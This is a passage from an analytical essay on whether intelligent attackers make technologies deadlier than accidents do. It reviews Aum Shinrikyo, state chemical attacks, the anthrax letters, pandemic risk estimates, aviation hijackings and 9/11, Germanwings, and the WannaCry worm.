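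By the estimate of 5,000 deaths, Bhopal killed more than 200 times as many people as Aum did, although nobody was looking for a way to kill them. A plant stored a large quantity of poison next to a crowded city, and its safety systems failed. The worst chemical accident has therefore killed far more people than the worst chemical attack by a private group, which counts against the idea that an intelligent opponent is the greater danger.

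The comparison changes when the attacker is a state. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* dates the first fully documented use of nerve agents to 1984, when Iraq used them in its war with Iran. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with a mixture of agents, and the toll came close to Bhopal's. The attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, involved sarin, as Aum's attacks had. Syria has denied responsibility, and estimates of the deaths vary widely.

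Those governments had factories, trained staff and military aircraft or artillery, and no police force was about to raid them, so they did not have to search more cleverly than Asahara. Their victims were mostly civilians without masks. Adequate resources and freedom from interference seem to explain most of the difference between Halabja and Tokyo, and adversarial optimization rather little. The First World War fits this pattern too. The armies on both sides kept changing their gases and masks in response to each other, which is adversarial optimization on an industrial scale, but by the usual estimate gas killed around 90,000 people, about 1% of the war's military dead.

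### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, possess or use chemical weapons. It regulates dual-use chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted use, such as medicine or farming, and held in a quantity that fits that use. Members must declare certain chemicals and facilities, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then visit. They must also make it a crime for anyone on their territory to do what the treaty forbids. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

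Precursor controls cover the ingredients of chemical weapons, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, began coordinating its members' export licensing in 1985, after Iraq had bought materials for its weapons from foreign companies. Exporters need a licence for the listed ingredients, so officials can notice a suspicious order before the buyer has made anything.

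None of this can explain why Aum killed so few people. The treaty was not yet in force, and the sect could buy the materials and equipment it needed on the open market. In a column that Lawfare excerpted, the journalist David Ignatius wrote that the police had evidence that the sect was producing chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Japan passed one in April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack. With such a law, the police could probably have acted after the Matsumoto attack, so the treaty's requirement for national laws fills an important gap.

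The treaty's effect since 1997 is harder to judge because chemical terrorism was already rare before then. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* says that terrorists' many attempts to use chemicals have had limited success, but also warns that groups and even individuals can make such weapons without intelligence agencies noticing. The Islamic State, which had money, territory and a university city, made chemical weapons. It used mustard agent and chlorine in Iraq and Syria, which had both joined the treaty by then. Few people died in those attacks, partly because the weapons were crude and American forces killed or captured some of the group's specialists.

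The treaty has not reliably restrained governments either. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after the Ghouta attack and under threat of American air strikes. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles, because nobody can steal or fire a destroyed weapon. I think its controls also make a large secret programme slower and easier to detect, but there have been too few such programmes to measure by how much.

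### Weak attackers or a lucky record

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after 1995, senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist chemical attack since 1995 has killed even a hundred people by poison. One explanation is that human attackers are weak optimizers, which keeps chemistry fairly safe. The other is that few capable groups have tried, and that the world has been lucky with those that did.

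Danzig compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are harmless but some are loaded, an image CNAS (2011) used to announce the study. The record provides little evidence against this comparison. Suppose that three groups with real resources have made a serious attempt, say Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and that each had a one in six chance of killing thousands with chemicals. The chance that all three would fail is (5/6)³, or 58%. If each had an even chance of success, it would be only 12.5%. The record is therefore decent evidence against the view that any rich and determined group can succeed, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming.

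The details of Aum's failure are more informative than the count. Ignatius concludes from the study that cults like this limit themselves, because their secrecy and hierarchy make it harder to use their weapons. If the groups most willing to gas strangers also tend to be the ones whose members flatter a leader and shut out experts, their incompetence is not just luck. But Tomomasa Nakagawa, the sect's doctor, told Danzig's team that he thought the sect would have achieved mass production within a few years. He was speaking with hindsight, and his colleagues had a history of exaggerating, but he knew the programme well and no longer had to please Asahara.

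If Nakagawa was right, Aum's lack of skill gave the police more time, which they nearly failed to use. The weak-optimizer explanation would then be true of the attacks that happened, but it would give little assurance about a group left undisturbed for longer. A more sensible leader could have avoided some of Aum's mistakes, but he would still have had to hide from the police, which would have made outside help just as hard to get. A government can remove that obstacle by sheltering the group and lending it experts, which is why Danzig and colleagues regard state backing as a special concern.

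## Biotechnology: the anthrax letters and pathogens that spread

If the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is right about who sent the anthrax letters of 2001, the attacker had the training and equipment that Aum lacked, and he got both from a government that employed him to protect people from anthrax. Anthrax is a bacterial infection that is often fatal if someone inhales the spores and is not treated quickly.

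The attacker posted the letters in two batches, one to news organisations in mid-September 2001 and the other to two US senators three weeks later. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people were infected, five of whom died. The dead included two postal workers and a 94-year-old woman whose mail had probably touched a contaminated letter, but none of the four known addressees. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail centre stayed closed for more than three years. The attacker doesn't seem to have wanted as many deaths as possible, since the first letters included an instruction to take penicillin and the second included a statement that the sender had anthrax.

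The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. His anthrax vaccine programme was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. He couldn't explain the late nights he had spent alone in the laboratory just before each mailing. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier pursued Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory, but later cleared him.

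The spores in the letters shared several mutations with those in a flask that Ivins looked after. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found this link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same mutations can also arise separately in different batches, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The council's committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It took no position on Ivins's guilt and could not tell how much skill the attacker had needed. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, faulted the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its genetic evidence. The FBI replied, in a statement quoted in PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, that it had never relied on the science alone. An insider remains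 the most likely culprit, but nobody has proved it.

### Aum's biological programme

Bleek knows of only one other attempt by a private group or individual, the Aum sect, to make and release anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon. Between 1990 and 1993 the sect repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly agents at places such as the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. The police didn't notice the 1990 releases. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings, and the police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that a 1999 survey found no one who had been made ill by the release there. Even members who had accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy.

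Bleek thinks the programme had more than enough reasons to fail, since several obstacles would have remained if the sect had overcome the one that probably stopped it. Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig and colleagues took less comfort from the failures. They suggest, in a summary reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, that failed attempts may be a warning, because a group that persists may eventually succeed.

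*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts the anthrax letters as the only successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. It treats a 1984 attack in Oregon separately. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning, but nobody died, and the group had meant only to incapacitate people temporarily.

Accidents and governments have done more harm than private attackers, as they have with chemicals. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how Japan used plague to start an epidemic in China during the Second World War, and how Soviet scientists later designed agents that were harder to diagnose and treat. The Soviet work was adversarial optimization in the full sense, because the scientists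 studied medicine in order to defeat it. But the paper found no evidence that any government had tried to make a biological weapon that could end humanity.

### A weapon that copies itself

Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an attacker can infect only the people his spores reach. In that respect it resembles sarin. A contagious disease can spread beyond the people first exposed. If each infected person infects R others, one case leads to Rⁿ new cases in the nth round of infection. If R is 2, the twentieth round alone produces about a million new cases (2²⁰). If R is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after an average total of ten cases, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but the outcome still depends much more on R than on the amount released.

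A small accident can therefore do as much harm as a large attack. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, which is why many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one common estimate it killed about 700,000 people, far more than any private attacker has killed.

A pathogen also changes after its release. Natural selection needs only copying, occasional copying errors, and some copies that spread better than others. When people take drugs or get vaccinated, the variants that best withstand these defences leave the most descendants and can soon cause most infections. The omicron variant of the coronavirus spread quickly in late 2021 partly because it could infect people who were immune to earlier variants. The virus had adapted to a change in the defence, as a human opponent would have, but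 it had no aims, no plan and no model of the people making vaccines. It therefore lacked the agency that Carlsmith, in a footnote, also says pathogens lack.

Natural selection favours the variants of a virus that spread best now, even if others could lead to better ones later. Doctors exploit this by treating HIV with several drugs at once. A mutation that resists one drug is of little use while the others still suppress the virus, so resistance to the whole combination rarely has time to build up. An intelligent opponent who knew the prescription could work on resistance to all the drugs at once.

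Selection also does not favour killing for its own sake. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to reduce its population of wild rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, because a rabbit that lived longer passed on more virus. The government had no way to keep the virus as lethal as it wanted. Diseases do not always become milder, however. If a disease spreads mostly before its victims become seriously ill, killing them does little to reduce its spread.

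A person who released such a pathogen would have chosen the harm, but evolution would do part of the searching afterwards. He couldn't control or stop the disease, and it might reach his own family. That should deter anyone who hopes to win a war or rule a country, but not someone who wants to destroy everything.

### The easy weapon and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would happen if such a person could easily obtain a weapon of mass destruction. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", physics has turned out differently and an individual can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Biology could supply a real case, and his example is do-it-yourself tools that would let anyone with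 basic biology training kill millions.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

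Bostrom points out that halving this group would not halve the risk. Suppose a million people could make the weapon and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being willing to use it. The expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%. If half of the willing people changed their minds, the chance would still be 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance for protection.

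This reply accepts the argument's conclusion for a technology other than AI. It avoids absurdity because it calls for exceptional restraint only if a weapon is both devastating and easy to make. But it depends very little on adversarial optimization, because if the weapon is easy enough to make and enough people want to use it, one of them will succeed without looking for a weak point in any defence.

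In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe call it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this sense, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson objects in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he hasn't seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. The stable record of terrorist attacks that Clauset and Woodard found is consistent with his doubt. But a black ball might appear without any preceding trend, so Hanson's objection is stronger against a gradual rise in danger than against a sudden one.

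### How many would-be attackers drop out

The thought experiment assumes away most of the obstacles that stopped Aum. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models such obstacles as a chain of separate steps that an attacker must complete before causing mass harm. In the model, power, meaning resources and ability, follows a power law, so a few actors have far more than everyone else. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives the chance that the whole plan works.

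To illustrate how quickly people drop out, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and 10 strong actors each have an 80% chance. The table gives the expected number who get through the whole chain.

| Steps in the chain | Weak actors who succeed | Strong actors who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

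With five steps, only one weak actor in 100,000 would succeed, and a successful attacker is about 33 times as likely to be strong as weak. With two steps, successful weak actors outnumber successful strong ones by about 16 to 1. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that the culprit in a biological disaster will probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They also find that reducing the number of steps can quickly reverse this. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was a strong actor in this sense, because he had already completed most of the steps through his job.

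Sandberg and Nelson also consider steps of unequal difficulty. If one step is very hard, it largely determines the risk, because the other steps have little room to become easier. Montague (2023) discusses this possibility but says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors pose most of the danger, which is true in their model only when the chain of steps is short. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former US defence official, have since argued that people working on AI and biology focus too much on the lone virus terrorist and too little on states and organised groups. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

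In the table, everyone gets one attempt at each step, but Aum kept trying. A weak actor with ten independent attempts at a step has a 65% chance of passing it (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and so a 12% chance of passing all five, more than 10,000 times the chance with one attempt at each. Persistence could therefore matter much more than the number of people who try, which is a good reason to take Danzig's warning seriously. But few real attackers would get fifty attempts, because they would run out of money or the police would find them. Even lax policing reduces the risk substantially if it cuts the number of attempts.

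It is less clear why so few people start. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and assumes that many people would cause a catastrophe if they could. If that is right, trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory are very important. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives more weight to substitution. AI's help with planning and logistics also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet give an attacker much reason to choose biology. Both explanations fit the record, because people who never start leave no evidence of why they didn't.

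### Estimates of the risk

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting both human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that he attributes about ten percentage points of that risk to AI whose aims conflict with ours and about three to engineered pandemics. These numbers are his own judgement, not derived from a model or a record of past events.

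Ord's case for worrying about engineered pandemics resembles Bostrom's. Ord argued in an interview that as biological tools become cheaper, the pool of people who can use them may grow thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include one of the very few who would want a worldwide catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes this argument and replies that Ord offers far too little evidence for a risk as high as one in thirty. Ord also points to weak international controls, but Thorstad answers that poor governance can make a risk worse but doesn't show how large the risk is.

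Thorstad adds that most experts are deeply sceptical of such claims. He partly relies on *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a paper by researchers at King's College London that treats the idea that amateur laboratories could equip terrorists as a myth. One reader objected that he had cited too few groups to speak for most experts. Another pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to about 2100, by which time amateur biology may be far more powerful than it was in 2023. The second reader is right about the dates, but a forecast that depends on the biology of the 2080s is very hard to check. I think Thorstad is right that Ord's estimate is poorly supported, but that doesn't show that the risk is small.

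Later forecasts have not settled the matter. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.01%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Both groups agreed with Ord that AI is the greater danger, but their estimates for pathogens differed by a factor of a hundred. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and some of the 80 were recruited because they studied catastrophes, so the experts' median may not represent the views of biologists in general.

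In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year, before allowing for further advances in AI. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic by 2100 would be about 20% (1 − 0.997⁷⁵). The estimate covers accidents as well as attacks. If the virologists' suspicion about the 1977 influenza is correct, an accident has already caused an epidemic of this kind.

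## Aviation: hijackings, airport screening and 11 September 2001

Hijacking offers a fuller record of attackers and defenders responding to each other than chemistry or biology does, because so many people tried it. Scientific American cites a count of 326 hijackings and attempts worldwide between 1968 and 1972, including 137 on flights from American airports. Many early American hijackers simply wanted to go to Cuba. They diverted eight airliners there in January 1969 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Perfecting the People Filter*. Even at the peak, hijackers struck fewer than one American flight in 100,000.

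The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a task force the following month. It developed a screening system that combined a profile of hijackers' behaviour with a metal detector (Reighard and Dailey, 1978, *Task force deterrence of air piracy*). Airlines began to use this system voluntarily in November 1969. Koerner (2013), in *The Skies Belong to Us*, reports that American hijackings fell to one each in January and February 1970, and that cleaners found guns and knives in the potted plants outside terminals. Hijackings soon rose again, which Koerner blames on flaws in how the airlines applied the system.

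Hijackers also began making new demands. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper released his passengers in exchange for $200,000 and parachuted from the rear stairs of a Boeing 727. Others copied him within months. The Conversation's *D.B. Cooper, the changing nature of hijackings* describes a device that airlines then fitted to keep the rear stairs shut during flight. The device prevented hijackers from escaping that way but did not stop them from bringing guns aboard.

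In February 1972 the FAA made screening compulsory, but the National Academies note that airlines could choose among the profile, metal detectors, identity checks and physical searches. That October, hijackers bound for Cuba killed a ticket agent. In November three men with guns and grenades seized Southern Airways Flight 49 and, as CFR Education recounts, threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor in Tennessee unless they received $10 million. The FAA responded with an emergency rule requiring airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag from 5 January 1973. Time's *Eureka Something Works* reported five months later that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner since, a result that had taken the defenders about five years to achieve.

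### Where the hijackers went

Other things changed besides screening. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that courts imposed sentences averaging almost 30 years from 1972 to 1974. Cuba also signed an agreement with the United States in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers. Because these changes came so close together, it is hard to say how much of the drop in hijackings was due to metal detectors.

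*Testing a Rational Choice Model* tries to separate these effects statistically. It finds fewer new attempts after airports put metal detectors and police at checkpoints, and fewer diversions to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. It also finds that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of earlier ones, but only if those had succeeded. The measures reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims, but the study found no significant reduction in terrorist hijackings. That makes sense if a hijacker who wants ransom will give up when success becomes less likely, while a political group has more reason to keep looking for a way to succeed.

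A group that does give up on aircraft may attack something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested for this kind of substitution with quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. Their method combines two techniques, and a simplified version for one kind of attack shows how the policy part works:

yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·Dₜ + noise

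Here yₜ is the number of attacks in quarter t, and D is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. The policy's immediate effect is c. Each quarter's attacks also depend on the previous quarter's, through b, so the long-run effect is c/(1 − b). With made-up values of b = 0.5 and c = −4, there would be four fewer attacks in the first quarter, six fewer in the next, and eventually eight fewer per quarter. The other technique, vector autoregression, gives each kind of attack its own equation, which also includes recent counts of the other kinds, so it can show a drop in hijackings being followed by a rise in kidnappings.

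Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricade themselves in with hostages. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run, while assassinations rose. A tougher American policy on terrorism, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests.

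These results fit the weak version's premise that attackers switch methods, but D turns on in early 1973 and stays on, so it also picks up any other lasting change that began at about that time.

A later meta-analysis estimated that the switch amounted to about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates evidence on crime policy. By that count, the additional attacks offset the entire drop in hijackings. But four of the five studies behind the estimates used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely measured the same history again. The count also gives a hijacking to Havana the same weight as an assassination. According to the NSF, the US science-funding agency, Sandler has argued that terrorists who bypassed fortified buildings to attack people may have caused fewer incidents but more human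 suffering.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, are less convinced that attackers inevitably switch. They followed groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, and found that some alternative kinds of attack rose while others fell. Crime researchers call such a fall a diffusion of benefits, because the defence also protects things it was not meant to protect. Attackers do switch to other kinds of attack, but nobody has reliably measured how often. To the extent that they do, the airlines' good record overstates the benefit of screening to everyone else, because attackers harmed people on the ground in place of some airline passengers.

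### The crew's cooperation becomes the weakness

No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and by 2001 the FAA considered domestic hijacking under control. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official US inquiry, found that the agency worried more about bombs. The FAA had 33 armed air marshals, none of whom guarded domestic flights. The airlines' checkpoint guide allowed knives with blades under four inches. A proposal to ban these knives had failed in 1993 because small blades were hard to detect and more false alarms would have lengthened the queues.

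If hijackers did get aboard, crews had instructions to meet their demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the army. This advice, called the Common Strategy, came from decades of experience with scores of hijackings. The longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But the advice depended on hijackers wanting something they could get only by landing.

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda took over four airliners using knives and, on at least some flights, an irritant spray and a bomb threat. Four of them had trained as pilots, so they didn't need the crew to fly. They wanted to use each aircraft, fuelled for a transcontinental flight, as a missile. Small knives were enough as long as everyone else on board expected to land and be released. A stronger cockpit door would have made little difference while crews were willing to open it. Earlier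 that year, a pilots' union official had told proponents of such doors that he would open one to save a flight attendant with a noose around her neck.

Most of the defence was designed to stop a different kind of attacker. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, a computer system or a check-in agent selected ten of the 19 hijackers for extra attention, but this affected only their checked bags. In most cases, the airline kept those bags off the aircraft until the passenger had boarded. This is a sensible precaution against someone who plants a bomb and stays behind, but it doesn't stop an attacker who plans to die on the flight.

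The idea of using aircraft as weapons predated the attacks. The hijackers of Flight 49 had threatened something similar in 1972, and the air-defence command had run exercises in the late 1990s in which terrorists used aircraft this way, although it assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad. Officials nevertheless gave more weight to how hijackings had usually ended. Clauset and Woodard's estimate that an attack this large was not a statistical outlier would not have helped them either, because it does not cover crew procedures or knives on board.

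United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark more than 25 minutes late, and the hijackers waited 46 minutes after take-off before they attacked. By then other hijackers had already flown into both towers of the World Trade Center. Passengers and crew telephoned people on the ground, and in at least five of the calls they discussed the attacks in New York. One caller said they had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The assault began at 9:57, about 70 minutes after the first aircraft struck. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the aircraft to throw the passengers off their feet, then crashed it into a field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

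The official defence was slower. A United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began warning his flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached Flight 93 only four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the captain was still asking him to confirm it. The hijackers didn't adapt well either. Their plan depended on the passengers' ignorance. The hijacker at the controls tried to announce that the aircraft was returning to the airport, but the passengers apparently never heard him. At least two callers said the hijackers knew about the phone calls and didn't seem to care.

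Since 11 September passengers have had good reason to fight any hijacker, so the method has largely stopped working. Later attackers turned to bombs, hiding one in a shoe in December 2001 and another in underwear in 2009. Neither exploded properly, and people nearby overpowered the bombers. In 2006 al-Qaeda supporters in Britain planned to carry liquid explosives onto aircraft in drinks bottles. Airports responded by screening shoes, restricting liquids and installing body scanners. Each measure was designed to stop the method used in the most recent plot, much as the Cooper device had been.

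### A locked door with the attacker inside

Regulators also required cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit at cruising altitude. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, interphone calls, knocking and finally violent blows on the door over the next ten minutes, according to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The door held, and the aircraft flew into a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

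Lubitz was seriously mentally ill, and neither his employer nor the aviation authorities knew of his relapse. He planned ahead, trying out the altitude setting on the previous flight when he was also alone in the cockpit. But he hardly had to search for a weak point, because his job put him on the protected side of the door, much as the anthrax attacker's job probably gave him access to the spores.

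The BEA concluded that a door can't protect against threats from both sides. This was already apparent in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people. Locked doors don't explain all of these deaths, however. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir flight got back into the cockpit and tried to raise the nose while his relief co-pilot pushed it down, and all 217 people on board died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his plane into the ground with his co-pilot beside him.

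Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that two authorised people always be in the cockpit. The BEA thought this could make suicide harder but would also let another person who might be dangerous into the cockpit. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. The BEA didn't recommend new cockpit doors because it considered attacks from the cabin the greater threat. Nobody can count how many hijackers the doors have deterred, so we can't tell whether the BEA was right.

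### Deaths from attacks and from accidents

Flying is now very safe. In 2024, by the airline industry's count, seven fatal accidents killed 244 people on board in about 40 million flights, or roughly one death per 20 million passengers. More people died in 2025, when the crash of Air India Flight 171 in Ahmedabad killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground, and a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67.

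Roughly 2,000 people died in airline accidents from 2015 to 2024. Deliberate attacks killed about 370, nearly all in the Germanwings crash and the October 2015 bombing of a Russian airliner over Sinai, which killed 224 people. Missiles that hit airliners by mistake killed about 210 more. These figures depend on some uncertain classifications. For example, some American officials suspected that a 2022 China Eastern crash, which killed 132 people, was deliberate. Even so, accidents probably killed several times as many people as attackers did.

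The largest events look quite different.

| Event | Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Four hijackings by al-Qaeda | 2,977, excluding the hijackers |
| Tenerife, 1977 | Two airliners collide on a runway | 583 |
| Japan Airlines Flight 123, 1985 | Faulty repair | 520 |
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | Bomb | 329 |
| Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014 | Missile fired from eastern Ukraine | 298 |

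The 11 September attacks killed about five times as many people as the worst aviation accident. With chemicals, the worst accident killed more people than the worst attack by private attackers. Of the victims on 11 September, 246 were passengers or crew and 2,731 were on the ground. Accidental crashes seldom kill many people on the ground because they seldom hit crowded buildings, but an attacker can choose to hit one. This is the best evidence in aviation that adversarial optimization can make a technology much deadlier than chance does. If 11 September is excluded, however, the worst aviation accident killed more people than the worst attack.

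### Why aviation could recover

Few people want to crash an airliner, and fewer still are willing to die doing it. That kept such attacks rare even when it was easy to board with a gun. The threat of prison and the loss of a refuge in Cuba could also deter hijackers who hoped to survive. Neither would have deterred the 11 September hijackers, who intended to die, so aviation relies much more on physical defences and the scarcity of such people to prevent attacks like theirs.

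Attacks on aircraft are also easy to detect. A hijacking usually becomes obvious within minutes, and investigators can often recover a recording of it, whereas the police in Tokyo didn't notice Aum's releases of germs in 1990. But attackers also learn from the publicity, as Cooper's imitators and the clusters of hijackings after successful ones suggest.

The 9/11 Commission found that the FAA had historically taken decisive security action only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot. Aviation survived this approach because no single attack came close to destroying the industry or the society around it. The United States closed its airspace to airliners for about two days after 11 September, then reopened it with stricter rules. The same approach would fail for a technology if the first successful attack with it could do irreversible harm, whoever the attacker was.

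An aircraft has no goals of its own, so defenders only have to stop the person misusing it, who can be outnumbered, locked out or arrested. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit, and his first officer locked him out. Passengers held him down while the first officer landed safely with the help of an off-duty captain. Once the passengers had restrained him, the aircraft did nothing to continue what he had started. The aircraft's lack of goals also helped Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot, because the autopilot carried out the descent he had set.

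## The internet: WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya were computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without a person sending each copy. WannaCry in May 2017 and NotPetya in June 2017 each spread around the world within days, and the American and British governments blamed a state for each. Unlike a hijacking, which ends when somebody restrains the hijacker, a worm can keep spreading after its author is caught. Worms therefore resemble a technology that attacks by itself more closely than sarin or an airliner does.

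### WannaCry and one domain name

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom for unlocking them. It used software stolen from the US National Security Agency to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reported 200,000 to 300,000 infected computers in at least 150 countries in less than a week.

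Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, and the United States followed in December. According to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*, the president's homeland security adviser said American intelligence pointed to an order from Kim. North Korea denied involvement.

Nobody knows what the outbreak cost. Johnson quotes the security company KnowBe4, which put the damage at more than $1 billion in the first four days. Cyence, a cyber-risk modeling firm, estimated a potential $4 billion, while CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* noted that other groups expected hundreds of millions. A week and a half after the outbreak, *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss* (Gallin, 2017) gave Cyence's figure as $8 billion. These quick guesses differ by a factor of ten or more.

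The harm to England's National Health Service (NHS) is better documented. According to HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, which summarises the government auditors' findings, WannaCry affected 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The defence failed in an ordinary way, even though the NHS's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install the patch for this flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*.

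Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, accidentally halted the outbreak, as the IELR Blog recounts. Each copy of WannaCry first looked up a long, meaningless domain name and encrypted the computer's files only if it couldn't find that name, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Hutchins saw that nobody owned the name and registered it, hoping to track the infection. New copies then found the name and shut down.

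He later guessed that the programmers had meant the lookup to detect researchers' test environments, many of which answer any request a suspicious program makes. If so, registering the name made every connected computer look like a test environment. Ofria's simulated organisms, which also hid from a test, evolved a way around his changes to it. WannaCry had no such process, so every copy kept the same rule however often it failed.

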